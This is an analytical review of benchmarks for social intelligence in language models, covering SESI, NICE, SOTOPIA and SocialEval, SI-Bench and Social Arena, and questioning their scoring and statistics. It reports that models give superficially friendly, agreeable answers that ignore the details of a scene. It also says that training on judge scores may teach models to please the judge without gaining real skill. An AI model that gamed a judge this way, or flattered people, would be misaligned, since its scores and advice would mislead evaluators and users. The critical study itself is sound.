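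Practice on similar questions can also raise scores, even if a model has never seen the test. The ZenGen team trained its models on new questions in the style of existing tests. This training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 54.5% to 70.1% on EmoBench but only from 49.2% to 52.5% on SoMBench. Some of the difference may reflect real learning, because part of the training focused on emotions. Still, the EmoBench score alone would suggest a much bigger improvement in social reasoning than the SoMBench score does.

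The answer options can also give clues. Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large, an early language model, on SocialIQA and then hid the story and question. The model chose correctly from the three options alone 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It scored 66% on the same set when it could see everything, so it could get more than a third of its advantage over guessing from the options alone.

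This happened even though Sap and colleagues had tried to prevent it. People tend to write wrong answers in a different tone from right ones, so the researchers took some of their wrong answers from correct answers to a different question about the same scene. For example, if Alex spills her dinner, "have slippery hands" is a sensible answer to what happened before, but a wrong answer to what she will want to do next.

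A pattern shared by all the stories in a test can also give away the answers. In Kosinski's stories the character was always mistaken, so a model could succeed by always choosing the place where the object wasn't. Shapira and colleagues compared these stories with ToMi's, which also include characters who know the truth. They put both sets into the same format and left out questions about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories and 52% on ToMi's.

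Finally, as with Jamie's shrug, a story may state outright what a person would have to notice. When Sabour and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draft scenes for EmoBench, it named the emotions and their causes in the text, so the researchers wrote the scenes by hand. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) explains that another test, SimpleToM, requires the model to infer characters' mental states. But the writer still chooses which facts to include, and a short story has little room for irrelevant ones. If the café scene mentions that Jamie answers emails at two in the morning, that detail is probably important. In a real conversation, Alex would have to pick it out from remarks about the traffic and the coffee.

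Such clues could be harder to spot in longer stories. SoMBench includes some, but models averaged about the same on them (58.9%) as on short ones (58.7%). However, SoMBench counts any story over 500 characters as long, so some of its long stories may take up less than a page.

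## Two tests built from psychological theory

Many tests of social awareness grew out of one kind of question, such as the false-belief story. Two others started from theories of social intelligence. Their developers listed the abilities that the theories describe and wrote questions for each, so that a low score would point to a particular weakness. Xu and colleagues built the Situational Evaluation of Social Intelligence (SESI) in 2024 from Goleman's scheme. Qi and colleagues based *NICE* (norm, interaction, cognition and experience) on eight theories and the opinions of 23 experts.

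### Goleman's eight components become five

SESI has five abilities, two for social awareness and three for social facility. Each comes with a standard question about the main character in a scene:

- *Empathy*: why does the person feel or act this way?
- *Social cognition*: is it normal for the person to act this way?
- *Self-presentation*: how can the person get their intentions across efficiently and accurately?
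- *Influence*: how can the person bring about the outcome they want?
- *Concern*: how can someone help the person?

Xu and colleagues' list leaves out attunement, synchrony and primal empathy. It includes empathy, but they define it as explicitly understanding and inferring what others think, feel and intend, which Goleman calls empathic accuracy. Omitting the three missing skills makes sense, since a written test can barely measure them. But they are the first three that the Association for Psychological Science's column on Goleman's book mentions. Without them, the list consists almost entirely of deliberate, high-road skills, which Goleman had criticised earlier work for concentrating on.

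Self-presentation also has a different meaning in SESI. Goleman's use of the term includes hiding a feeling, whereas in SESI it means stating one's intentions accurately, which is closer to what Albrecht calls clarity.

Xu and colleagues criticise earlier tests for ignoring social facility. In their own facility questions, the model chooses what somebody should do from four answers. This half of SESI is therefore a situational judgement test and has the limits of that format.

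### From Reddit posts to questions

Xu and colleagues wanted real problems instead of invented ones. They found them in the relationships forum on Reddit, where 3.4 million members ask for and give advice. They turned posts into questions in six steps:

1. They collected the forum's 1,000 most popular posts from 2023, leaving out any with several updates or links to other sites.
2. GPT-3.5 summarised each post as a situation of three sentences and a single question.
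3. GPT-3.5 read the five most popular replies and condensed them into one sentence, which became the correct answer.
4. The researchers gathered two kinds of wrong answer. "Question-switching" answers are correct answers to a different question about the same scene. "Reversed" answers, which GPT-3.5 wrote, disagree with the correct answer but still sound reasonable.
5. For each question, they kept the three wrong answers that followed least from the correct one.
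6. Experts removed questions that tested the wrong ability, had no correct answer or had more than one.

The result was 100 questions for each ability. In one question, a roommate's boyfriend has been staying in the poster's flat for over a month. He is rude and has gone through the poster's belongings. The model has to say how the poster can deal with him. The correct answer is to check what the lease says about guests, involve the landlord if necessary, and ask for a lock on the bedroom door.

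A question-switching answer to the same question is that the poster may feel frustrated and violated and should address the behaviour. That is true, but it explains how the poster feels, not what to do. A model can reject it by noticing that it doesn't answer the question, which takes careful reading but very little understanding of how roommates get along. Sap and colleagues had used the same method in SocialIQA so that style wouldn't reveal which answers were correct. In SESI, correct and wrong answers have nearly the same length and emotional tone, so those clues won't help a model guess.

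The scenes are real, but the summaries remove much of what makes real problems hard. They average 44 words and contain only the details that GPT-3.5 included. Condensing five replies into one sentence also hides any disagreement among them. If three people tell the poster to talk to the roommate first and two say to go straight to the landlord, the correct answer may combine both suggestions or leave one out.

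### What thirteen models scored

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them from 2023 or earlier. GPT-3.5 scored highest at 55.2%, just ahead of GPT-4 at 54.4%. Mixtral 8x7B scored 50.8% and the largest Llama 2 model 49.4%, while most of the others scored between 32% and 43%. Guessing would give 25%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models had much room for improvement, but they give no human score, so it's hard to tell whether 55% reflects weak models or questions with debatable answers.

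GPT-3.5 had also written the summaries, the correct answers and the reversed answers, so its first place is suspicious. When it condensed five replies into one sentence, it selected which advice to emphasise, and it may have been more likely to pick answers with the same advice when it took the test. Its writing style alone can't explain the result, because it wrote the wrong answers too. Xu and colleagues could check whether writing the answers helped GPT-3.5 by having another model write them and seeing whether GPT-3.5 still came first.

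The lead itself is tiny. On 500 questions, 55.2% is 276 correct answers and 54.4% is 272. The standard error of a score near 55% is

√(.55 × .45 ÷ 500) = .022, or 2.2 percentage points,

so a difference of less than one point is no evidence that GPT-3.5 was better. It is more surprising that GPT-4 didn't clearly win, since it did much better than GPT-3.5 on nearly all the academic tests in the study. Xu and colleagues take the low correlations between SESI and those tests as evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability in models.

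The original GPT-3, davinci, scored lowest at 0.4%, or two correct answers out of 500, when guessing would have given about 125. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how a model can do so much worse than chance. Its evaluation, like that of Xu and colleagues, lets the model write freely and then uses a program to look for the answer. A base model such as davinci has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. It may add another sentence to the story without naming an option, and the program then marks it wrong.

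To reduce this problem, Zheng and colleagues gave models at least one worked example before most tasks. With one example, davinci got 35% on a school reading test. Xu and colleagues used the same prompts for their academic tests, and eight of their nine academic scores for davinci are identical to those in *GPT-Fathom*. If davinci saw no example before SESI, its 0.4% is almost certainly a formatting failure. The score would then not measure how well the model understood people, and would not belong in a comparison of SESI with other tests.

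### Friendliness as an error

Xu and colleagues sorted 50 wrong answers from each model by cause. Some sidestepped the question, and some were too general to be useful. For most models, though, the largest group was answers they call "superficially friendly", which follow a fixed friendly pattern and ignore the details of the scene. For example, when somebody had harmed the main character, models recommended tolerance regardless of how serious the harm was. Xu and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences pushes models to be agreeable in general and makes them miss such differences.

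The way the wrong answers were written could produce the same pattern. In the roommate question, the correct answer is firm, so an answer that takes the opposite side will probably be lenient. If Reddit users mostly favour firm advice, most answers that take the opposite side will be lenient, and even a model that picked wrong answers at random would look too friendly. A fair check would include questions whose correct answer is forgiving and count how often models wrongly choose the harsh one.

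Two later tests give the diagnosis some independent support. *SocialEval* (2025) scores whether a model reaches its goal in a scripted scene and which interpersonal abilities it shows along the way. It found that models tend to behave positively even when this makes them fail. *NICE* has a question about a first meeting in which one option is to bow at 180 degrees. Ten of the 14 people ranked this option last. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second in all three attempts, and GPT-5.5 explained its ranking by describing the bow as polite. Both models ranked the right option first, so an ordinary multiple-choice question wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

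*ZenGen* warns that when a test gives one overall mark for how an interaction went, a model can get credit for being agreeable, cautious or kind without understanding the relationship or what the people in the scene know. One of SESI's strengths is that it penalises this habit in scenes that call for firmness.

Xu and colleagues also tried changing the models' personality by adding a description to the prompt. The prompt described an "agreeable" model as good-natured, cooperative and trustful, and a "disagreeable" one as assertive, competitive and sceptical. All six models did better with the disagreeable persona than with the agreeable one, by about five percentage points on average, whereas in people agreeableness usually goes with higher social intelligence. The table also shows a third persona, "close-minded", which describes someone practical, down-to-earth and less inclined to think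 independently.

| Model | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Close-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 49.8% | 55.5% | 58.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 38.0% | 35.4% | 41.6% | 39.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | 42.8% | 40.8% | 45.7% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.4% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| Vicuna 33B | 32.4% | 26.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.4% | 51.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

Xu and colleagues think the disagreeable persona cancels out the models' excessive friendliness. The difference between the first two personas fits this explanation, and so does their finding that telling models to show *high* social intelligence lowered their scores, especially for empathy and concern. The researchers think that instruction made the models even friendlier.

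The comparison with no persona is less convincing. The disagreeable persona raised five of the six scores, but GPT-3.5 gained only 0.3 points. Mixtral gained the most, 9.6 points, but Xu and colleagues give its score without a persona as 50.8% in their main results, which would cut the gain to 5.2. The close-minded persona also raised five of the six scores by about as much, though its description has nothing to do with being less friendly. GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 60%, with the open-minded persona. Some of these changes probably come from adding any description at all to the prompt.

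Other small changes to the prompt also affected scores. Models generally did better when the scene addressed them as "you" than when it described "a person", and of the occupations they were assigned, every model did best as a salesperson. Models told they were male did better than those told they were female, but this difference disappeared when the prompt instead gave them a role such as father or mother. Xu and colleagues compare these effects with the influence of personality, gender and social roles on people. But telling a model that it is a salesperson doesn't give it a salesperson's experience, and the results seem to show mainly how much a SESI score depends on the instructions.

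### How experts built the list for *NICE*

Qi and colleagues combined eight theories, including those of Thorndike, Guilford, Gardner, Salovey and Mayer, and Goleman, while Xu and colleagues adapted one popular book. Qi and colleagues organised the theories around *social information processing*, a theory of children's social adjustment that Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge set out in 1994. *PsycheMME* (2026) summarises it as linking noticing and interpreting social cues to clarifying one's goals and selecting a response. In the café, Alex notices Jamie's remark about the three people who left, takes it as a sign of doubt, decides he wants to reassure Jamie, and chooses what to say.

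Experts then revised the list in four stages:

1. Ten experts described social intelligence in AI in interviews, which the researchers broke down into 1,256 coded passages.
2. Sixteen experts rated each proposed component on whether it was necessary, relevant and distinct from the others. The content validity index, roughly the share of experts who approve of a component, was .92.
3. Five experts discussed the remaining disputes and voted anonymously on eight of them, merging components that overlapped.
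4. Nine experts compared the components in pairs and said which was more important. The researchers turned the comparisons into weights, leaving out two experts whose judgements were too inconsistent. (Someone who puts perception above communication, communication above learning, and learning above perception has contradicted himself.)

The final framework has four categories, divided into 11 dimensions and 34 narrower skills called facets. *Cognition* is taking in and interpreting social information. *Interaction* is acting on it, and includes communication, using emotional information, managing relationships and staying consistent as a character. *Experience* is learning from other people's behaviour and from feedback. *Norm* covers cultural rules, responsibility and morality, which are supposed to guide the other three.

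Crick and Dodge put clarifying a goal between understanding a situation and responding to it, but *NICE* goes from cognition to interaction, with no separate dimension for goals. The questions on morality may cover some of this. Still, the manipulative Alex who hires Jamie cheaply understands Jamie well and responds skilfully, but has the wrong goal.

Two researchers wrote 137 questions, adapting about two-thirds of them from earlier tests and experiments. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they deliberately avoided taking scenes directly from real life. A real problem usually requires several abilities at once, so nobody can tell from a wrong answer which ability failed. Each *NICE* question is meant to test a single facet. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the questions less realistic. Such controlled questions can be used to locate a particular weakness, but not to find out how a model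 combines its abilities in a messy situation.

Twelve evaluators who hadn't written any of the questions then rated each one for clarity, neutrality and whether it measured what it was supposed to. The writers revised any question that averaged below 3.5 out of 5. Questions on learning by observing and imitating others had the lowest average on the last criterion, 3.8. This isn't surprising, because a model answering one written question can't observe anyone. It can only work out what somebody in the scene ought to learn.

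For each question, the test-taker ranks three responses from best to worst and gets credit only if the whole order is right. There are six possible orders, so random guessing scores 16.7% on average. Ranking is harder than just choosing the best response, because someone who always picks the best one but can't tell the other two apart would score about 50%.

### Whether models did better than people

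Five leading models averaged 75.1% on *NICE*, compared with 70.4% for 14 people, all native Chinese speakers with at least some university education. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored highest, with just under 79% each, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest, with 71%. Weighting the dimensions by importance reduces the models' average lead from 4.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

Qi and colleagues report that this lead is highly significant, meaning that a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand if models and people were equally good. But each model took the test three times, and the calculation treats the 15 attempts as if they came from 15 different models. The researchers also set the models to choose the most probable word every time, which makes each model's answers nearly the same on every attempt. On the communication questions, a model's three attempts were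 all right or all wrong 78% of the time. Qi and colleagues cite this figure to show that the models' failures are systematic, but it is also a good reason not to count the attempts separately.

Using one average score per model changes the calculation. The five averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the 14 people's scores have a standard deviation of 3.2. The standard error of the difference is therefore

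√(3.5² ÷ 5 + 3.2² ÷ 14) = 1.8 points.

The lead of 4.7 points is about 2.6 times this, compared with 3.8 times in the original calculation. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance rises to between 3 and 4%. The models probably did do better on these questions, but the evidence is much weaker than "less than one in a thousand" suggests. Even this calculation assumes that the five models are a random sample, but Qi and colleagues chose them because they were among the best.

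A different set of questions could also have changed the result. More than half of the lead comes from two of the 11 dimensions, self-consistency and social responsibility, which Qi and colleagues designed partly with AI in mind. Self-consistency includes showing the stable traits "of a single model". Social responsibility includes protecting private information and explaining a language model's reasoning so that people can follow it. People have had little reason to practise the skills that are specific to language models. Without the 24 questions on these two dimensions, the models' lead would be about 2.5 points.

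### The weakness in communication

In Qi and colleagues' analysis, communication was the only dimension on which people clearly beat the models, by 51.8% to 42.8%. Each of the five models also had its lowest score on communication. Qi and colleagues see this as a consistent weakness and trace it to three facets: multi-turn conversation, nonverbal communication, and synchrony.

There are only 12 communication questions, so nine percentage points is about one question. The average person got roughly six right, and the average model roughly five. If each model counts once, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. The original analysis found the gap only narrowly significant. Qi and colleagues also compared models and people on 11 dimensions, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant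 by luck.

The results for single facets are even less reliable, because the twelve questions are divided among six facets, an average of two each. On conversations over several turns, models were 52 points behind people, but Claude Opus 4.7 got every question right and Qwen3.6-plus got every one wrong. On nonverbal communication, Qwen3.6-plus and Gemini got everything right, while Claude and GPT-5.5 got everything wrong. With two questions, a model that gives the same answers each time can score only 0, 50 or 100%, so one unusual question can create a gap of about 50 points. Qi and colleagues call the results on nonverbal communication and synchrony exploratory, but still include both in their conclusion that the models are weak in three skills.

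The communication questions may also be flawed. People as well as models found communication the hardest dimension, as both would if the questions were vague, and the evaluators gave these questions the lowest average rating for clarity and stable rankings.

The order of the models is also odd. Gemini and GPT-5.5, the best two overall, did worst on communication, and Claude Opus 4.7, the worst overall, did best. The correlation between the two scores is about −.9, which doesn't support Qi and colleagues' conclusion that communication is a relatively independent skill, because independent scores should have almost no correlation. A real trade-off between communication and the rest of social intelligence seems unlikely. With five models and scores that differ by less than two questions, chance is a better explanation, or else stronger models interpret something in these questions differently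 from the experts who ranked the answers.

Even a reliable gap would be weak evidence about how the model would handle a long conversation, because the model reads the "several turns" as text in a single question and never takes part in the conversation.

### Comparing the two lists

Both tests are meant to cover social intelligence as a whole, but they weight its parts very differently. The abilities in the two tests match only roughly because Qi and colleagues group them differently. For example, *NICE* includes influencing people under relationship management. The table gives SESI's five abilities 20% each and uses the experts' weights for *NICE*.

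| Part of social intelligence | SESI | *NICE* |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and understanding people | 20% | 36% |
| Knowing social rules and norms | 20% | 11% |
| Expressing oneself and communicating | 20% | 16% |
| Influencing, supporting and getting along with people | 40% | 16% |
| Learning from others and from feedback | – | 16% |
| Staying consistent | – | 5% |

A model that understands people well but gives poor advice would therefore do better on *NICE*. A developer might want to know which list is right before fixing the weaknesses that either test reveals.

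A list like this is usually supported by expert judgement, on which content validity mostly depends. *NICE* has much more of this evidence than SESI, where experts checked the finished questions but, as far as the published method shows, had no part in choosing the five abilities. The approval rate of .92 for *NICE* shows that the experts found its components sensible, but not that they would have preferred this list to another. The researchers had drawn the components from well-known theories and expert interviews, so much agreement was likely from the start.

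Other tests use different lists, sometimes drawn from the same theory. *SI-Bench* (2025), which uses real conversations between people, also starts from Goleman's division into awareness and facility. But it scores models on five aspects of their reasoning, such as whether they identify a person's motivation and intent, and on three aspects of the reply, including whether it moves the relationship forward. SoMBench sorts its tasks under 17 abilities. Goleman's theory is evidently loose enough to support many different lists, so basing a test on it is weak evidence that the test has the right parts.

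Wang and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a list in advance. In *Social Arena*, people who compared models' replies had to explain their preferences in their own words, and the researchers sorted these comments into 100 criteria. Six of the ten most common were about behaviour, such as calming a conflict, repairing a relationship or seeing a matter through. No ability in SESI or *NICE* closely matches seeing a matter through. In the café, Alex might do this by helping Jamie decide what to do about his weekends as well as sympathising.

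Models' strengths and weaknesses varied greatly across the 100 criteria, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a small set of dimensions chosen beforehand is inadequate. But their method relies on people's comments, and people may not notice when a reply tactfully avoids a sore subject. Comments that sound different, such as "calms the conflict" and "repairs the relationship", may also describe the same skill.

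By the standards that Kang and colleagues applied to tests of people, SESI's empathy questions should all rank models in a similar order, and that order should differ somewhat from the one its influence questions produce. If both sets always produced the same ranking, reporting two scores would add nothing.

SESI is better suited to this check than NICE because it has more questions for each ability. With 100 questions, a model's score has a standard error of about five points. With 12 questions, the standard error is about 14 points, so a model that scores 43% on communication might have a true score anywhere from about 15% to 70%. Both studies tested too few models to find out how many separate abilities there are. That would require scores from perhaps a hundred models, many of them closely related.

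Researchers could also use each test to check the other. If the same models took both, their empathy scores on SESI should agree more closely with their *NICE* scores for social understanding than with their *NICE* scores for communication. That would be useful convergent evidence because SESI uses multiple-choice questions about Reddit problems in English, while *NICE* uses Chinese scenes and rankings. It would still be weaker evidence than Campbell and Fiske wanted, because both tests consist of short written scenes with ready-made answers.

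Some differences between the lists don't need settling, because they reflect different uses. Consistency matters in a companion chatbot, since people will be upset if its personality changes every evening, but it doesn't matter to someone who wants one-off advice about a roommate. Developers can use usefulness to decide which abilities to include and how much weight to give them, but not to show that the abilities are separate. To test that more directly, a developer could train a model only on conversations over several turns. If its communication score rose while the others stayed the same, that would be good evidence for treating communication as a separate ability.

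## Testing social facility in conversation

Picking a good reply from a list doesn't show that someone could have thought of it. In the café, Alex has to come up with his own words and then respond to Jamie's answer. Jamie may say "It's fine" and stare at his cup, and Alex must decide whether to ask again. Alex's earlier remarks also limit what he can say later. If he opens with a job offer, he can't then present himself as a friend with nothing to gain.

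A conversation can be harder or easier than a series of separate replies. A speaker who gets each turn right 90% of the time, independently, gets through ten turns without a mistake .9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. But speakers can repair their mistakes. If Alex sees Jamie wince, he can apologise, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure that.

Conversational tests reproduce different parts of a real encounter. Some include a partner who replies, and others use real scenes or human graders. None of the tests below fully combines all three.

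### Two characters with private goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that several later ones extend. In each *episode*, two characters meet in a scene, each with a goal the other can't see. They interact in text, taking turns to speak, gesture, act physically (such as by playing music), stay silent or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. GPT-4 drafted 40 characters and 90 scenes, which the researchers checked and corrected. Each scene is played by five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

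In one episode, Zane, played by GPT-4, is selling a new Samsung phone for $650 and has a target of $610. Giselle, played by a person, wants to buy it for $454, with a bonus if she pays less. Giselle says that a shop would charge about the same and give her a warranty. Zane comes down to $620 and tells her that this is slightly above his target, which helps her bargain. She offers $400, adding that she doesn't know where the phones came from or whether someone has altered the parts.

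Suppose Zane finally gives in at $440 but resents the hint that he is dishonest. The table shows Giselle's scores for this ending and for a friendlier one in which she pays $500. The scores are invented but follow the guidance Zhou and colleagues gave their human raters. For example, reaching an agreement scores only 0 or 1 for relationship, because a 5 would mean that strangers had become best friends.

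| Dimension | Range | Question about Giselle | Pays $440, Zane resentful | Pays $500, both content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Did she achieve her goal? | 9 | 5 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Was she natural and in character? | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did she learn anything new and important? | 2 | 2 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did she reveal anything private? | 0 | 0 |
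| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Are they on better or worse terms? | −2 | 1 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did she break any norms or laws? | −1 | 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Did she gain or lose? | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | 19 ÷ 7 = 2.7 | 18 ÷ 7 = 2.6 |

Giselle loses three relationship points and one point for social rules by driving a hard bargain, but she still has the higher average. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a later version of the test, describes this plain average of the seven scores as reflecting overall social intelligence. Using it therefore means accepting that a $60 saving can outweigh offending a stranger. Thorndike left open whether that is wise, and no one has argued for the answer the average implies.

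The dimensions can also conflict within a single remark. In a scene with two prisoners, Sasha has to persuade Lily to confess. The model playing Sasha begins by admitting that Sasha once covered up her brother's crime, but Lily still refuses to confess. The admission lowers Sasha's score for keeping secrets, though people sometimes share secrets to win trust.

### What the first models and people scored

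GPT-4 did best of the four models tested in 2023, averaging 7.62 for goal completion. GPT-3.5 averaged 6.45, Llama 2 70B 5.38 and MPT-30B 4.10. Llama 2 had done about as well as GPT-3.5 or better on standard written tests, but in conversation it often slipped out of character, ignored what the other character had said or failed to move the exchange forward. A test without a conversation partner would probably have missed some of these faults.

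Models differed much more on some dimensions than on others, so the seven dimensions don't influence the ranking equally. Goal completion and believability account for about two-thirds of GPT-4's overall lead over MPT-30B, while secrets and social rules contribute almost nothing. A model could become noticeably better at keeping secrets without its overall score changing much.

Zhou and colleagues also had people take part in 20 especially difficult tasks, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a model. When people talked to GPT-4, they averaged 5.95 on goal completion and GPT-4 averaged 4.85. Human raters, who didn't know which participant was the model, saw a similar gap.

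People bargained better than GPT-4. As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened with its target price of $454, so haggling could only raise the price. People were also more persistent. In a scene about choosing music, GPT-4 suggested that each character pick a few songs, while people tended to hold out for what they wanted. Compromising gained GPT-4 little goodwill, since its relationship score was 0.70 and its human partners' was 0.60. It also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with people's 16.8, partly because it kept repeating the other person's point before answering.

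However, the researchers had chosen those 20 tasks because GPT-4 was likely to do badly on them. The results show that people could beat GPT-4 on tasks where it was weak, but not that they would have beaten it across all 450.

### Newer models and the effect of the partner

Models have improved a good deal since then. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *Social Arena*, tested GPT-5.5 with four partner models. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.66 for goal completion and 2.45 for relationship across SOTOPIA's 90 scenes, and 7.99 and 2.18 on a difficult subset. Both goal scores are higher than the 2023 averages for all models and for people, but the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash instead of GPT-4, and the difficult subset was different. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) counts 70 difficult tasks,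 not 20, which fits the 14 scenes in *SocialRL* if each has five pairs of characters.

A model's score also depends on its partner. In the difficult scenes, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.49 for goal completion with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, but 6.95 with a copy of itself. These scenes involve more conflict, and a capable partner defends its own goal. On another set of 259 scenes, GPT-5.5 did better with its copy, achieving its goal 79% of the time compared with 57% with the small model, perhaps because more of those goals required cooperation. In a scene where two characters look for a mutual friend, Zhou and colleagues had likewise seen GPT-4 fail because Llama 2 kept ignoring its questions.

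A model that is better at achieving its goals can be worse at maintaining relationships, as two small models show. In the difficult scenes with GPT-5.5 as partner, Qwen3-8B scored 6.58 for goal completion and −0.07 for relationship, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.18 and 2.49. Adding the two scores gives 6.51 and 6.67, so a combined score would rate the models as about equal, even though Qwen3-8B usually achieves more of its goal without improving the relationship, and Qwen2.5-7B improves the relationship but often fails at its goal. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.5 scored 6.95 and 2.28 with the same partner.

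Researchers now train models on such scores. In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), rewarding a model for relationship and knowledge as well as goal completion raised its goal completion score by 7.9%. This suggests that getting on with people helps a model achieve its goals. But training also teaches a model to produce responses that its judge scores highly, which may not be the same as social skill.

In an example from *SocialRL*, Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster, without spoiling the mood. Before training, the model playing Ethan mostly agrees with whatever Benjamin says, and Benjamin proposes a one-minute limit. The model scores 0 for its goal, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Benjamin having proposed the solution. After training, the model suggests a timer, accepts Benjamin's proposal of ninety seconds, and gets full marks. The relationship improves by the same amount in both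 conversations, but Ethan gets the shorter limit in the one that scored 0. The untrained model may just have been lucky, but a tactful person might well prefer Benjamin to think the limit was his own idea.

### Scripted scenes

GPT-4 generated SOTOPIA's scenes, drawing partly on existing collections of social situations. Mou and colleagues instead took situations from film and television scripts for AgentSense (2025). According to *SocialRL*, they turned these into 245 templates, then filled the templates with different characters to make 1,225 scenes, an average of five per template. This lets a tester see whether a model handles a situation well only with certain characters.

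AgentSense scenes can include more than two characters, and a model has to pursue a social goal and infer private information from the dialogue. For example, a character might need to find out which of three former colleagues is about to resign. The character could learn this and still offend everyone else, so it makes sense to score the goal and the inference separately.

GPT-5.5 achieved its goals 91.7% of the time on AgentSense in the *SocialRL* comparison. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, reached 86.0% without special training. The gap was much wider on the set of 259 scenes, where the same two models scored 69.0% and 52.4%. The goals in AgentSense may be too easy to separate good models from moderately good ones, at least with this judge.

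SocialEval uses hand-written scripts in two languages. It gives one score for reaching the goal (outcome) and separate scores for interpersonal abilities (process). An outcome score alone can be a poor measure of social skill. Suppose Alex wants Jamie to take next weekend off. Jamie might agree only because his manager has just cancelled the work, and Alex would score well without showing any skill. Or Alex might listen and argue well but score badly because Jamie is afraid of losing his job and refuses.

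Process scores have the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by showing standard signs of skill, such as naming the other person's feelings, even when they do no good in the scene. SocialEval found that models behave positively even when this makes them fail. That finding depends on having both kinds of score, because with process scores alone, the models' warmth might have looked like a strength.

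### Real conversations

*SI-Bench* argues that scripted scenes miss the way people actually talk, so it uses 2,221 conversations from a Chinese social networking app. The conversations include dialect and slang, and each ends with a difficult message, in which the other person might hint at something, be sarcastic, turn down a suggestion, suddenly go cold, or ask how serious the user is about them. The model writes the user's reply.

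Three graduate students scored replies from eight models to 312 of these conversations. A reply got 0 if it was stiff or damaging, 5 if it was acceptable but passive, and 10 if it handled the moment skilfully and took the lead. The students separately scored the models' explanations of each situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the models for replies, at 5.94, compared with 6.40 for a human expert. The expert was a single graduate student in psychology, and another person could easily have scored above or below the model.

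The scoring in *SI-Bench* suits an app where people are trying to impress each other. An excellent reply has to show "social value and personal charisma". If someone asks whether the user is chatting with other people, a plain, honest answer might get only 5. The same answer could be ideal between old friends, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model would converse well in other settings.

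Each model wrote one reply directly and another after reasoning step by step about the other person's motive, its cause and their attitude, then about the user's aim and strategy. Surprisingly, the graders preferred the reasoned reply less than half the time for all eight models, from 31% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 49% for GPT-4o. In one example, the analysis called for a change of subject from a phone call. The reasoned reply changed it abruptly, while the direct reply moved gently from negotiating about the call to keeping the other person company.

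However, reasoning raised the average scores of three of the eight models. For Qwen 2.5 Max, the average rose from 4.47 to 4.85, although the graders preferred its reasoned reply only 39% of the time. This can happen because graders had to pick a winner even when the scores were equal. Suppose that in 100 conversations the reasoned reply scores five points higher in 30, the direct reply scores five points higher in 22, and the other 48 are ties. The reasoned replies then average 0.4 points higher, but if the graders choose the direct reply in 39 of the 48 ties, the reasoned reply wins only 30 + 9 = 39 times. Reasoning may therefore have prevented some bad replies while making many adequate ones slightly less natural.

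It's also unclear whether reasoning itself or this particular five-step form causes the problem. The human expert's average also fell, from 6.40 to 6.13, when using the form. Some of the models, such as Doubao 1.6 Thinking, probably reason before answering, so their "direct" replies may have involved reasoning too. When the researchers removed the step about strategy, replies got worse for all four models tested. Removing the steps about the other person's motive or attitude improved replies for some models and worsened them for others. The result is weak evidence that models should think less before replying, but it is a good reason to test replies with and without a set procedure.

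*SI-Bench* uses real conversations and human graders, but the person who sent the difficult message never sees the model's reply. Nobody knows, therefore, whether the reply would have kept the conversation going.

### Human votes and Elo ratings

*Social Arena* also stops after one reply, but it compares far more models and kinds of scene. It tests how well models stay in character, understand people and behave suitably. Wang and colleagues collected 17,676 human votes on 5,702 scenes, with at least three votes on each comparison. The 15 models form 105 possible pairs, so there were at most about 56 comparisons per pair on average.

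Elo turns these results into one rating per model. If model A has a rating of R_A and model B has a rating of R_B, the standard formula for A's expected score is

E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

Suppose A is rated 1,000 and B 1,100. A's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.25) = .36, and B's is .64. After the vote, A's new rating is

new R_A = R_A + K × (actual score − expected score),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The constant K sets how quickly ratings change, and 32 is a common choice. If voters prefer A's reply in the café scene, A gains 32 × (1 − .36) = 20 points and B loses 20. If they prefer B's, B gains only 32 × (1 − .64) = 12 points, because the system already expected B to win. A draw moves about 4 points from B to A.

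Elo ratings only compare models with each other. Under the usual rules, a vote that both replies are good counts as a draw, and so does a vote that both are poor. If every model's advice to Jamie got worse by the same amount, the ratings would not change.

GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 ranked highest, with similar ratings, and three smaller models (Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo 3.1 32B) ranked lowest. The order of the top three probably means little, because the ratings are imprecise. Each model took part in roughly 14 × 56 = 784 comparisons, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, or about 12 Elo points.

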